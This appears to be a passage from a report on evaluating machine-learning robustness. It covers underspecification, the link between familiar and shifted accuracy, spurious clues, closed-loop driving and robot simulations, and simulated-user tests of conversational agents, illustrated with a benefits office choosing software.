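The stress test was about when doctors order blood tests. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel, and those who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but among records with a creatinine test, its rate was 6.2% from midnight to 6am and 9.2% from 6pm to midnight. A model can therefore use a test's timing as a clue to risk, but timing reflects the hospital's routine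 as well as the patient's kidneys, and another hospital's routine may be different.

The researchers shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, and in a second version they also removed blood tests outside a basic panel of seven. If a model relied only on the state of the kidneys, its predictions should have barely changed. The table shows the lowest and highest scores for the midnight-to-6am window. The score summarises the trade-off between precision and recall, adjusted for how rare kidney injury is, and higher is better.

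| Records | All 15 models | Five models differing only in seed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.42 to 35.63 | 35.42 to 35.63 |
| Times moved | 33.52 to 35.16 | 34.82 to 35.16 |
| Times moved, tests removed | 32.29 to 34.25 | 33.72 to 34.25 |

The spread across all the models grew from 1.21 to 1.96 points. Among the five that differed only in seed (all LSTMs, a common type of neural network), it grew from 0.21 to 0.53. These differences are small, but the models could still differ greatly in individual decisions. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of the five, which scored 35.43 and 35.51 on the unaltered records. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra tests, one model withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but only 423 of these warnings were withdrawn by both. The first model also issued 394 new warnings and the second 764, with 103 in common.

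Some change in the predictions was reasonable, because kidney function varies over the day and the missing tests contained medical information. But that can't explain why two models with the same training data and design reacted so differently. Relying on recorded times also didn't improve performance on held-out data. A model trained without them scored 36.8 overall, slightly above the range for the other 15. That model could still infer the time of day from the remaining data with 85% accuracy, so removing the column of recorded times did not remove the information about time of day.

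Results from the other fields were similar, though some were weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary held-out images, even after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of images. The accuracy of ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but for most types chance could explain the difference. The researchers also trained 100 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 were between 83.4% and 84.4% accurate on ordinary held-out sentences, but these scores barely predicted which models would fail a stress test for shortcuts, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must agree.

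*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a later study of face classifiers, also varied the models' design and training settings. Accuracy on a second collection of faces differed by up to 3.5 points between models, about three times the spread on the original collection.

A robustness result therefore applies to the trained model that was tested and may not hold for another model trained by the same procedure. Even if the benefits office's supplier retrains its software on the same data and reports the same accuracy, the office still has to repeat its own tests.

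### When accuracy on familiar data is a good guide

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained over 3,000 models of many kinds and tested each on familiar data and on data that had changed in some way. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the models often fell close to a straight line. Some of the changes came from real applications. For satellite images from later years, scored by the region where each model did worst, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. For wildlife photographs from new camera positions, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

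The paper offers a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Suppose each case has a label of +1 or −1 and d measurements. Their averages are μ for the +1 cases and −μ for the −1 cases, with random noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is then right with probability

acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that in the new setting the signal is α times as strong, the noise is γ times as large, and μ also moves by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

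acc′ = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

When there are many measurements, a random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle with θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Dropping that term and applying the inverse of Φ gives

Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc).

The relationship no longer depends on the weights, so every linear classifier falls on the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%. Both get worse, but their order stays the same. A buyer could use such a line to choose between products, but would need some labelled data from the new setting to find the line's slope and learn how many mistakes to expect.

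The pattern failed badly in a medical case. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which differed mainly in staining and imaging. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The pattern also failed under some synthetic corruptions, particularly plain random noise.

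A line can fit well across models with very different abilities yet predict little about models of nearly equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues included a wide range of models, some trained on as little as 1% of the data, whereas D'Amour and colleagues studied models of nearly equal accuracy, so both sets of findings can be true. If one product is 70% accurate on familiar documents and another is 95% accurate, the office can be fairly confident about which will do better on new ones. If the figures are 94% and 95%, it needs to test both products directly on new documents.

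### Misleading clues

The mathematical model assumes that Δ is unrelated to the classifier's weights. This assumption fails when the classifier relies on a clue that is absent or misleading in the new setting. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argue that many benchmarks contain no such clues. Their main example of such a clue comes from a collection of chest X-rays used to train models to recognise a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would do well on similar X-rays but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

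Salaudeen and Koyejo call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the changed data. Such a benchmark can't show whether a model would ignore a misleading correlation, because following one doesn't lower the model's score. They worked out the conditions under which a benchmark can show this, and found that benchmarks meeting those conditions do not show accuracy on the line. Many of the image datasets they examined in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of benchmarks, did show it. The satellite, wildlife and tumour images that Miller and colleagues used also come from WILDS. In a separate collection of two million comments from news sites, Salaudeen and Koyejo found that misleading correlations were a problem for text as well.

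They advise preferring benchmarks without the straight-line pattern, not averaging over datasets, and choosing models with tests that reflect the intended use. The first recommendation suits a researcher who wants to compare methods of ignoring misleading clues. It makes less sense for a buyer, since a test drawn from the buyer's own work might show the pattern because that work contains few misleading clues. The office would do better to look for misleading clues like the chest tube in its own data. For example, if caseworkers stamped incomplete claims before scanning them, a system trained on those scans could learn to recognise the stamp.

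Other studies confirm that misleading clues can weaken or even reverse the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two models that handle both images and text after extra training on questions with misleading visual clues. As the share of such questions in the training rose, the models got better at handling other types of misleading clues but worse at ordinary questions. An evaluation with only ordinary questions would therefore have ranked the version least resistant to misleading clues first.

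Developers can't easily estimate the loss in performance without testing for it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of predicting a model's performance on changed data and found that the methods failed when groups in the data differed by a strong misleading correlation. On groups without such a correlation, the methods usually ranked models roughly correctly.

### Whether one kind of reliability brings others

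General suites often lead to a single overall score, which makes sense if the qualities behind it tend to improve together. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team to examine this with more than 500 models. The models recognised animal species, detected cancer in medical images or identified land use from satellite pictures. The study varied the measure of error as well as the inputs, using five measures:

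- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on somewhat different data, such as images from another hospital's scanner
- ability to recognise data too unfamiliar to judge, such as a new type of tumour
- calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- accuracy under deliberate attack.

Almost every change to the training improved only one of these. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on somewhat different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the recognition of unfamiliar cases. The team's technical paper, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also points out that improving one measure did not necessarily harm the others. The trade-offs that Tramèr and Boneh proved for certain attacks therefore seem less typical of reliability as a whole.

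The main exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns a loosely related task from a large amount of data. It raised the combined reliability score by more than 10% while slightly lowering accuracy on familiar data, and training on images paired with language worked best. Taori and colleagues also found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural changes, but the gains were uneven. The best model in their comparison reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

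Calibration might matter more to the benefits office than resistance to attacks, because staff could check the uploads for which the software reports low confidence. Given CSET's finding, the office would have to measure calibration separately, since a good score on blurred documents would be little evidence of good calibration.

### Multimodal and language models

Current models have had far more pre-training than those in the early experiments, and many accept both images and text. Testers have made general suites harder in response. *LAION-C* (2025) found that recent vision models averaged close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C's distortions, but scored lower and differed more from one another on its own stronger distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 settings. One of its two question sets depends mostly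 on what is in the picture, and the other depends more on reasoning.

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues moved closer to specific uses by giving a language model descriptions of six settings, including driving, factory inspection and satellite imaging, and having it choose suitable corruptions for each from a fixed list. It chose artificial clouds for satellite images and grid distortion for factory images. Of three models that match images with text, CLIP was the most robust overall, but another, SigLIP, did relatively better in some settings. A buyer with one of those uses could therefore have chosen the wrong model by relying on the overall ranking.

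These tests are still only partly specific. The researchers checked that the language model's choices were consistent and plausible, which is weaker than checking them against pictures from real factories or clinics. They also changed some of the tasks. In the medical test, for instance, the models had to identify the type of scan, while a hospital would more likely want a diagnosis. Because the tests don't include how often each corruption occurs in practice, a buyer could not put the results straight into the weighted-error formula.

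Where correct answers were unavailable, Koddenbrock and colleagues measured how often a corruption changed the model's answer. For K altered versions of an image x, the flip rate is

FP(x) = (1/K) Σ [f(xₖ) ≠ f(x)],

where f(x) is the answer for the original, f(xₖ) the answer for the kth altered version, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. This saves the cost of labelling images, but the classifier that answers "dogs" to every input would get a perfect score.

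Accuracy can also mislead. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption and examined how each model spread its confidence over the possible answers. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making that spread less reliable, partly because unstable changes turned wrong answers into right ones. An office that sends low-confidence cases to staff would be worse off with such a model than the model's accuracy suggests.

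Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary accuracy predicts performance under changed conditions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. If robustness there means how little accuracy a model loses, the result is compatible with accuracy on the line, since a model can lose more accuracy than another and still be more accurate under the changed conditions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pre-trained models did well on datasets where the researchers controlled the changes, but often did less well on real-world datasets. It also found that misleading correlations were much harder for models than the other changes it tested, even several of those combined.

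For language models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's prediction error on familiar text was a better guide to its error on computer code, which was unfamiliar, than several measures of its internal structure. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data as so predictable that it statistically removes the link before comparing results on different unfamiliar datasets. Taori and colleagues made the same kind of correction for images.

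### Effects of people and feedback

All these experiments compare test sets, whose contents don't change in response to the model. In a hospital, however, a model's warning about a patient's kidneys might lead a doctor to order another creatinine test. The time of that test would enter the patient's record and could affect the model's next prediction six hours later. A model that treats extra tests as a sign of danger might then raise its risk estimate because of its own earlier warning. Doctors might also start to ignore a model that warns too often, making even its correct warnings less useful.

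D'Amour and colleagues could not have observed either effect, because the doctors in their records had already ordered all the tests. Replaying old benefits claims has the same limitation. To study such effects, testers therefore need real people or a closed-loop simulation, such as a simulator for a whole driving system.

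## Driving and robot simulations that test the whole system

Researchers can use closed-loop driving simulators to check whether a component that performs well on recorded data also performs well as part of a complete vehicle.

Simulators also greatly reduce the amount of real driving needed. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, then by the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, also give a figure of hundreds of millions of kilometres, and note that a software change can make new evidence necessary.

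### How testers build a scenario simulation

Testers first specify the system's intended operating conditions, such as road types, speed range and weather, and then turn these into scenarios with adjustable parameters. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for software that keeps a car in its lane. It describes the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings with 32 attributes, including the shape of the road and the speed of the car. Constraints exclude combinations that break physical limits or traffic rules, such as a car exceeding 20 km/h on a steep, curved road. Choosing a value for every attribute produces one scenario, and the simulator calculates how the cars and pedestrians in it move.

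The attributes had over four billion possible combinations, and a single scenario could take 20 to 30 minutes to run. At 20 minutes each, running them all on one computer would take more than 160,000 years. The team instead chose 90 scenarios that cover every permitted pair of attribute values at least once. This set catches a fault that appears whenever it rains on a curved road, but it may miss one that also requires a particular kind of lane marking.

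Covering pairs also tests rare combinations as much as common ones, so the share of scenarios that end badly is a poor estimate of how often the car would fail on real roads. Estimating that rate requires data on real traffic. Among the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, one calibrated simulated city traffic against real traffic data, and another took everyday driving situations from recordings. Others rebuilt scenes from crash evidence or maps. Crash evidence helps find dangerous situations, but it mostly shows where human drivers fail, and software may fail in other situations.

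Testers can also have a program search for failures, for instance by tightening a bend until the car leaves its lane. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, could improve the search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random scenarios in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* and found no advantage. They attributed this partly to a learning method that had to sort continuous quantities into a limited number of categories. Their redesigned program did outperform random search. Testers need a correction such as importance sampling to turn the results of a search into a failure rate.

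Finally, testers need a score that measures how much errors harm the task. Ul Haq and colleagues measured the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and treated a departure of about one metre or more as unsafe, so a steering error counts against the software only if it takes the car that far.

### Recorded tests and closed-loop drives

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared recorded and closed-loop tests of 45 networks that steer a car through a simulated town. In the recorded test, each network predicted the steering of an expert program that knew the map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. In the closed-loop test, the network had to steer the car to a series of destinations. The comparison therefore changed the measure of error and the treatment of time together, and widened the system boundary to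 include the car's movement, although the expert program still controlled the accelerator and brake.

Among the better half of the networks, the usual measure, average squared steering error, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town. Two networks that differed only in the balance of their training data had errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066 there, but the first completed 36% of its trips and the second completed 56%. In another pair with similar prediction accuracy, one network crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips.

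The prediction improved a lot when the researchers added recorded images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, which raised the correlation to 0.77. The expert rarely drifts off course, so its forward camera seldom records what a network would see after a mistake. The side cameras partly supply those missing views. Changing the measure of error also helped. Checking only whether the network steered in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight ahead) gave a correlation of 0.65, even without the extra images.

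Closed-loop measures can also give conflicting results. The average share of the route completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. A car that stops at any sign of danger may commit few infractions but complete little of its route, so Codevilla and colleagues recommend using several measures.

A simple calculation shows how small errors can add up. If a steering error is treated as an error in the car's direction of travel, the distance that the car drifts sideways is roughly

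drift = v Σ sin(εₜ) Δt,

where v is the speed, εₜ is the error in degrees at step t, with opposite signs for left and right, and Δt is the length of a step. At 30 km/h, a constant error of 2.5° moves the car about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. Ul Haq and colleagues used this speed and time to set the pass mark for their recorded test at an average error of 2.5°. A constant error of 1° would easily pass, yet without correction it would move the car a metre in about seven seconds. An error that alternates between 1° left and 1° right has the same average size but leaves the car close to the centre of its lane.

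Ul Haq and colleagues tested three publicly available steering networks in each of 90 scenarios, both on recorded data and in a closed-loop drive. The table shows how many scenarios produced each combination of results.

| Network | Passed the recorded test, drove safely | Passed the recorded test, drove unsafely | Failed the recorded test, drove safely | Failed the recorded test, drove unsafely |
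|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests gave different results in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, nearly always because the network passed the recorded test but drove unsafely. In one scenario, the error on every recorded image was below 1°, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

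The car drove unsafely in 83% of all 270 runs. It did so in 74 of the 76 runs (97%) after a failure on the recorded test, and in 77% of the runs after a pass. Because the networks drove so poorly overall, a failure added only moderately to what a tester already knew, and there was little reassurance in a pass.

To save simulation time, the team then looked for conditions in which the recorded test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting that the tests would agree was right 71% of the time, and it applied to only one of the networks.

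In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella questioned how much of this disagreement came from the closed loop. They saw two problems in the original comparison. It averaged steering errors over a whole drive, so a long stretch of good driving could hide the errors in the few seconds before the car left the road. It also took the correct steering angles from an autopilot, which often followed a different path from the network, so the two received different images.

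Their replication used a radio-controlled car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated version of both. They disturbed the camera images with corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's general suite. For each drive that ended off the track, they examined only the last three seconds. They matched each image to the most similar one in the training data and treated the human driver's steering in that training image as correct.

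With this method, the component test and the closed-loop result agreed in 94% of simulated runs for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of runs for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over the whole simulated drive, the component test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

The replication shows that the network usually makes large errors just before a crash, and that a long average can hide them. It doesn't show that recorded tests can replace closed-loop ones, because the researchers could identify the last three seconds only after the car had left the track. The images also came from the network's own drives and, like those from the side cameras in Codevilla's experiment, showed the road from positions that a good driver would rarely reach. The lesson for testers with only recorded data is to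 include such images and to look at the worst few seconds as well as the average.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the link between current tests on recorded data and performance on the road as unclear. To improve these tests, it proposes a simple measure for existing recordings.

### Component errors that barely affect the vehicle

A recorded test can also be too pessimistic. In Stocco's experiment, the physical car stayed on the track in 36 undisturbed runs, but the component test predicted failure in nine of them. In one case, the human driver had corrected the car's course after taking a bend too fast, while the network steered almost straight ahead. In another, the network began turning left a few frames before the human did. The test counted both as large errors, although the network was only driving differently from the human.

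The same question arises with deliberate attacks on a car's vision. Researchers often report how many images an attack makes an object detector misread. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* examines outcomes for the vehicle, such as collisions. This 2023 study tested three earlier attacks that hide objects such as stop signs or pedestrians from four popular detectors. It placed the detectors in a simulated system with object tracking, planning and control, and found limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle as a whole.

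Object tracking is one reason the two results can differ. Suppose a car's tracker keeps a stop sign in memory until the detector has missed it in ten consecutive images. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign in half of all images at random, the chance that it misses any particular ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the attack might hardly ever make the tracker drop the sign. But if the attack causes the same percentage of misses in long unbroken runs, for instance whenever the sign is far away, the tracker offers much less protection.

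An attack developed in the same study takes the rest of the vehicle into account, so the protection that other components provide has limits. An organisation that relies on such protection should test it. In the benefits office, a caseworker might correct most wrong flags on an ordinary day but hardly any when there is a backlog.

### Injecting faults into simulated robots

Driving researchers mostly change the road or the images, but a tester can also disturb a system's instructions, commands and timing. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, did this with digital twins, detailed virtual copies of physical systems. Their simulated two-armed robot had to perform six tasks, including handing over a block, opening a microwave and placing a container on a plate. Two control programs operated the robot.

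The method uses eight types of fault. Testers can hide an object from the cameras, leave the object out of a written instruction, swap two objects in the instruction, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay an arm or mistime a handover. Some faults apply only to certain tasks or programs. For example, one program takes no written instructions, so the two instruction faults don't apply to it. This leaves 74 combinations of task, program and fault.

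For each run, the testers check four things separately:

1. whether the fault took effect
2. whether the robot encountered the resulting danger
3. whether it broke a safety rule
4. whether it completed the task.

The second check matters because a robot that drops a block early in the task never faces a badly timed handover. Without this check, the run could look as if the robot had handled the fault.

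Tian and colleagues compared EAST with other ways of choosing tests and gave each method 600 attempts. The table shows the results. The last column counts the combinations that at least one valid test covered, given as a range from the lowest to the highest total over five repetitions.

| Method | Valid tests | Broke a safety rule | Broke a rule but completed the task | Combinations covered, out of 74 |
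|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 (35%) | 82 (16%) | 63 |
| Random choice of suitable faults | 546 | 197 (36%) | 93 (17%) | 53 to 59 |
| First suitable fault on a list | 600 | 248 (41%) | 106 (18%) | 12 |
| The simulator's general random changes | 600 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

The three methods that injected faults produced 281 runs in which the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. A test that recorded only task completion would have counted all of them as successes. In one run, the testers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong position before eventually placing it correctly. It did the same in all ten repeats with a different random seed. This violation is fairly mild, and a buyer would want to know how many of the 281 runs involved something worse, such as a collision.

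EAST covered the most combinations, but random choice found slightly more violations and more distinct patterns of failure (39 versus 27). A buyer who wants evidence on every type of fault would have reason to prefer EAST, but for a developer who only wants to find faults quickly, random choice did at least as well in this experiment.

The zeros in the last row probably follow from the study's definitions, so they may not be strong evidence against general tests. A run counts as a safety failure only if the robot encountered the danger that a specific fault was meant to create. The general random changes included no such fault, so the robot could have knocked something over without adding to the count.

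The same rule makes it hard to tell how many violations the faults caused. In a separate check with 200 runs per fault type, violations occurred in 67 or 68 runs for each of five very different faults. Such similar totals suggest that some violations may have come from the tasks or the control programs. Counting every broken rule in undisturbed runs would help settle this. All the runs were also simulated, and contact forces, sensors and timing can differ on a physical robot.

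### How well simulations match physical vehicles

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier than reality misses failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. False alarms arise when the simulator is harder than reality or just different, and engineers then spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

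Ul Haq and colleagues looked for both problems by matching simulated drives to stretches of real dashboard video with similar steering. The average steering error on simulated and real images differed by about 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2° for Chauffeur. For Chauffeur, the difference exceeded 2.5° in a third of the matched pairs, and in all of those the error was larger on the simulated images. The simulator would therefore have raised false alarms about Chauffeur but been fairly accurate for the other two, which shows that a simulator good enough for testing one system may not be good enough for another.

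These matches were loose, because two drives with similar steering can look different. When Stocco and colleagues matched drives in the same way, Autumn's errors on simulated and real images had clearly different distributions in 30 of 31 sequences. They then used a neural network to turn each real image into its simulated counterpart, so both showed the same scene. After that, the differences were mostly negligible or small. This is good evidence that image style need not matter much. It is less informative about whether the simulator contains the right scenes, since every scene came from a real drive.

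Virtual and physical tests also agree more easily on images than on whether a car passes a test. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of virtual and physical testing, apparently *Mind the Gap!* (2021), that found 60% transferability. Their own physical tests used a small car at about 5 km/h on a single track. Such a track can't reproduce how a full-size car on a wet motorway depends on tyres, brakes and other drivers.

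Larger comparisons exist, but few measure safety directly. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 compared simulated results with matching real ones. Across all 235, 107 studies reported measures of sensor data or perception, such as how accurately a system detected objects, and 96 reported driving behaviour, such as speed. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses. The review covers peer-reviewed research and leaves out industrial reports, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

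Testers can narrow the gap by replacing parts of the simulation with real equipment. In 28 of the studies, a physical car drove on a road or track while responding to a partly or fully virtual environment. This lets testers see how the car's real brakes respond when a virtual pedestrian steps out, without endangering anyone. However, the pedestrian still moves as the programmers expect. Twelve studies aimed to make pedestrians and other vulnerable road users more realistic, but only one reported a measure comparing how people behave in simulation and in reality. In that study, human drivers did the drive both in a real vehicle and in virtual reality.

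## Simulated users and comparisons with real people

Systems that talk to people are harder to test in simulation than systems that only have to avoid them. A simulated pedestrian needs a path and a speed, but a simulated customer or patient needs background facts, a goal and sensible responses to whatever the system writes. Language models have made such characters easy to produce, and recent studies have begun to check how closely the characters resemble real people.

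### How a simulated-user test works

Medical schools have long used actors similarly to test students. The actor, called a standardised patient, presents the same symptoms and history to every student, and an examiner scores the conversation against a checklist. *MedPI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems that talk to patients, describes such encounters as part of the gold standard for evaluation.

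In a simulated-user test, a language model takes the actor's place:

1. The tester writes a profile with a persona, a goal and some facts, and shows it only to the simulated user.
2. The simulated user and the system exchange messages. The system has to ask for any facts that the user doesn't volunteer.
3. If the job requires it, the system can use tools, for example to look up an order or request a blood test.
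4. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, compares the result with the right answer.

The benefits office could test a chatbot for claimants this way. The simulated claimant might have lost her tenancy agreement but still have a letter from her landlord, which she mentions only if the chatbot asks what other papers she has. The grader would check whether the chatbot told her to send the letter.

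Much of the research on simulated users concerns τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions with tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A simulated customer wants, for example, to return an item or change a flight. The agent has a database of orders or bookings and a list of company policies. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent if the database is in the expected state and fails it otherwise.

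Medical tests differ mainly in how the simulated patient reveals information. In *MedKGEval* (2025), the patient mentions one or two findings per message and asks for a diagnosis after mentioning them all. *AutoMedic* (2025) converts ordinary exam questions into conversations and filters out questions that don't suit the format. Its patient knows the symptoms, and a second simulated character supplies test results on request. CRAFT-MD (2025) uses separate agents for the clinician, the patient, the grader and a medical expert. *ClinDEF* (2025) argues that such tests often rely on small, fixed sets of cases that may have been in the models' training data. The conversational format doesn't solve this problem, because a model that remembers the case can name the disease without asking good questions.

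Simulated patients can also be too straightforward. A real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) criticises some studies for treating the patient as a static source of information. Its test uses 3,000 simulated patients from 21 medical departments, with more varied behaviour.

### Splitting one instruction over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that conversations expose problems that fixed questions miss. It splits the instructions for existing benchmark tasks into pieces. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks only when the boy will be ready, then gives the numbers one message at a time. A model that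 answers before the user mentions the melting may give three hours.

A cheap language model played the user. It could see all the pieces but revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and wording it naturally. A program graded each answer the model under test attempted. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out, so a model could make several wrong attempts and still succeed.

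Each model also received the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the pieces together as a list. The information and the grading stayed the same, so the list and the conversation differed mainly in whether the pieces arrived all at once or over time. Laban and Hayashi ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores on the lists averaged 95% of those on the original instructions, so rewording lowered scores only slightly. In conversation, scores were 39% lower on average than with the original instructions.

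The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one kind of task, in which the model has to issue the right commands to other software.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in a list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

A buyer who tested these models with complete instructions would have seen almost no difference between them, but in conversation the best model was right about twice as often as the worst. This was an extreme case. On maths problems, the same four models stayed within about nine points of one another.

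Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses to models guessing at missing details, offering complete solutions too early and then relying on their own wrong answers. They also point to the models' long replies, which contained more assumptions that the models could then confuse with the user's requirements. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better.

The study also separates a model's ability from its consistency. Each model attempted each instruction ten times, and from the scores S the researchers calculated

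aptitude = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mainly became less consistent. But these measures are crude for the four kinds of task whose answers are only right or wrong. Whether a model succeeds in two runs out of ten or eight, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A large fall in the success rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged, so it is safer to rely on average scores.

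Simple fixes helped only partly. When the simulated user repeated all earlier pieces in every message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still well below the 90.9 it scored when it got all the pieces at once in a list. A single summary at the end raised the average to 76.6, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. Making the models' output less random didn't solve the problem either.

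Laban's team retested the six tasks in February 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

Training can close more of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to wait for all the details before answering. They then gave one version of each model the whole problem at once and another version the same problem in pieces, and trained the second to bring its final answers closer to the first's. Five open models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance on maths problems, so the models had been able to solve the problems but had failed to do so in conversation. But Chen and colleagues used the same procedure to split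 the instructions for training and testing, and they also tested the models with a simulated user. The models may partly have learned to deal with that kind of user.

Real conversations can be harder or easier for a model than these simulated ones. Laban and Hayashi say that theirs are not representative, and suspect that they underestimate the losses, since the simulated user always supplies every necessary fact and never wanders off the subject. But few real people reveal exactly one fact per message. When the researchers split 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight, the two models they tested had trouble even with two. The benefits office's chatbot could therefore have similar problems with a claimant who sends one payslip and explains in a second message that she has since changed jobs.

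### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues repeated the τ-bench tasks with 451 adults in the United States, who were given the customers' instructions and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulated users, each based on a different language model. This varied only the person or program that produced the agent's inputs.

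The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and completed 77.8% with the most favourable ones. People often wrote very short messages: 29% of theirs had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, got an error, tried again in a different format and took eight turns in all. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers often politely suggested something else.

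To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by how close its frequency is to the frequency among people:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

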